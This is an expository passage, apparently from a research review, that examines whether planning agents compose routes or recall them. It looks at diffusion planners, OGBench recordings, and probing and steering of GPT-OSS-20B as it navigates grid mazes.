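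Their other test is *closed*, meaning that every state on the way is familiar. The agent trained on boards with three boxes, one of which was already in place, and then had to place all three. Most of the methods did nearly as well as in training, including *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn from how each recorded run turned out and have no explicit way to pass values between runs. For both kinds of method, larger networks narrowed the remaining gap more than the choice of method did.

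The result for larger networks seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that extra layers did not help. But their networks imitated recorded actions, while these networks estimated values, and the tasks were different. If the result for value networks holds more widely, tests of withheld routes will become less able to distinguish search from trained choosers as networks grow. The agents also gathered their own experience, so some could have carried out a withheld task by accident during training.

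A system can even compose an explicit plan without comparing alternatives. *Diffusion planners* start from random noise and gradually turn it into a path. A composing version makes several short paths at once, adjusting each to fit its neighbours, and joins them. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) describes one that learned from 160-step stretches and joins nine short paths into a 992-step plan for the giant ant maze.

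The pieces may not fit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, describe a case in which one piece approaches the join through an upper corridor and the next leaves through a lower one. Each piece is fine, but the joined path goes through a wall. Their remedy is to let neighbouring pieces share some of their starting noise. In a simple model with two corridors, noise with correlation χ makes the pieces agree with probability

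$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\chi$$

The pieces agree half the time with no shared noise, and two thirds of the time with a correlation of 0.5. The change improved results on OGBench's stitch tasks and added almost no computing time.

The method of Zhang and colleagues produces one path, with no alternatives to score against it. The path is new and depends on the goal, but the method does not compare predicted results, which the working definition requires. A composed detour therefore rules out recall of the whole route but does not establish search. If a plan runs through a wall exactly where two pieces meet, that mistake suggests that the plan was composed, since a route recalled whole has no such joins.

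### The recordings behind the planner results

The planner in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* learned from OGBench's standard recordings, not the short pieces. The standard recordings for the mazes, called navigate, may cover much or all of a test route, so the planner's success there does not show that it found routes absent from training.

Recall is less likely with the cube recordings. The arm moves cubes at random, so each move is common, but with four cubes, an exact series of moves from a test's starting arrangement to its goal should be rare. Nobody designed the recordings to exclude such series, though, and one would have to search them to find out how many they contain.

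The policies' results without the planner partly substitute for that search. The cloned policy never solved the four-cube task alone, so it had not simply memorized the solutions. In the medium maze, hierarchical cloning did equally well with or without the planner, so an observer who sees it reach a goal cannot infer whether the planner was running.

It is still unknown how often the planner's winning sequence was new. The most direct way to find out would be to train the same planner on short pieces, and the comparison could include the simpler methods that choose a single policy or plan single actions.

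### A language model in grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies several of these tests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text drawing of a grid with walls and a goal. The model reasoned in writing and then moved one square at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. The researchers generated the grids at random, so the model probably could not recall whole routes.

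The share of the model's moves that matched a best move according to A\* fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and it was 67% in the mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the model relied on a habit such as preferring to move right.

The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. When it needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model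 had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. An agent's choice of route can thus reflect an association from training even when it is heading for its goal.

The researchers then trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The classifier identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of direction toward the goal.

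This test helps separate bad information from a missing goal, but the figures are less conclusive than they look. The model's moves matched the real grid 86.9% of the time on average, more often than they matched the decoded map. On an open floor, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so some of the recovered mistakes would match by chance. The match improved when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but extra positions also make a move more likely to count as correct.

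A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did better on long sequences before the model had reasoned, getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

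The researchers used the decoder to look for the moves that the model went on to make, not for routes that it considered and rejected, so the results cannot show whether the model compared alternatives. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed accordingly only if they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model named its move. Changing a single layer at the places where the classifiers had read the maps had no effect. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, altering the decoded plan usually changed the route.

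The walls stayed fixed during each run, so the model never had to replace a route that had closed. A more direct test of detours would block a passage halfway through a run and check whether the decoded plan changes before the model reaches that passage.
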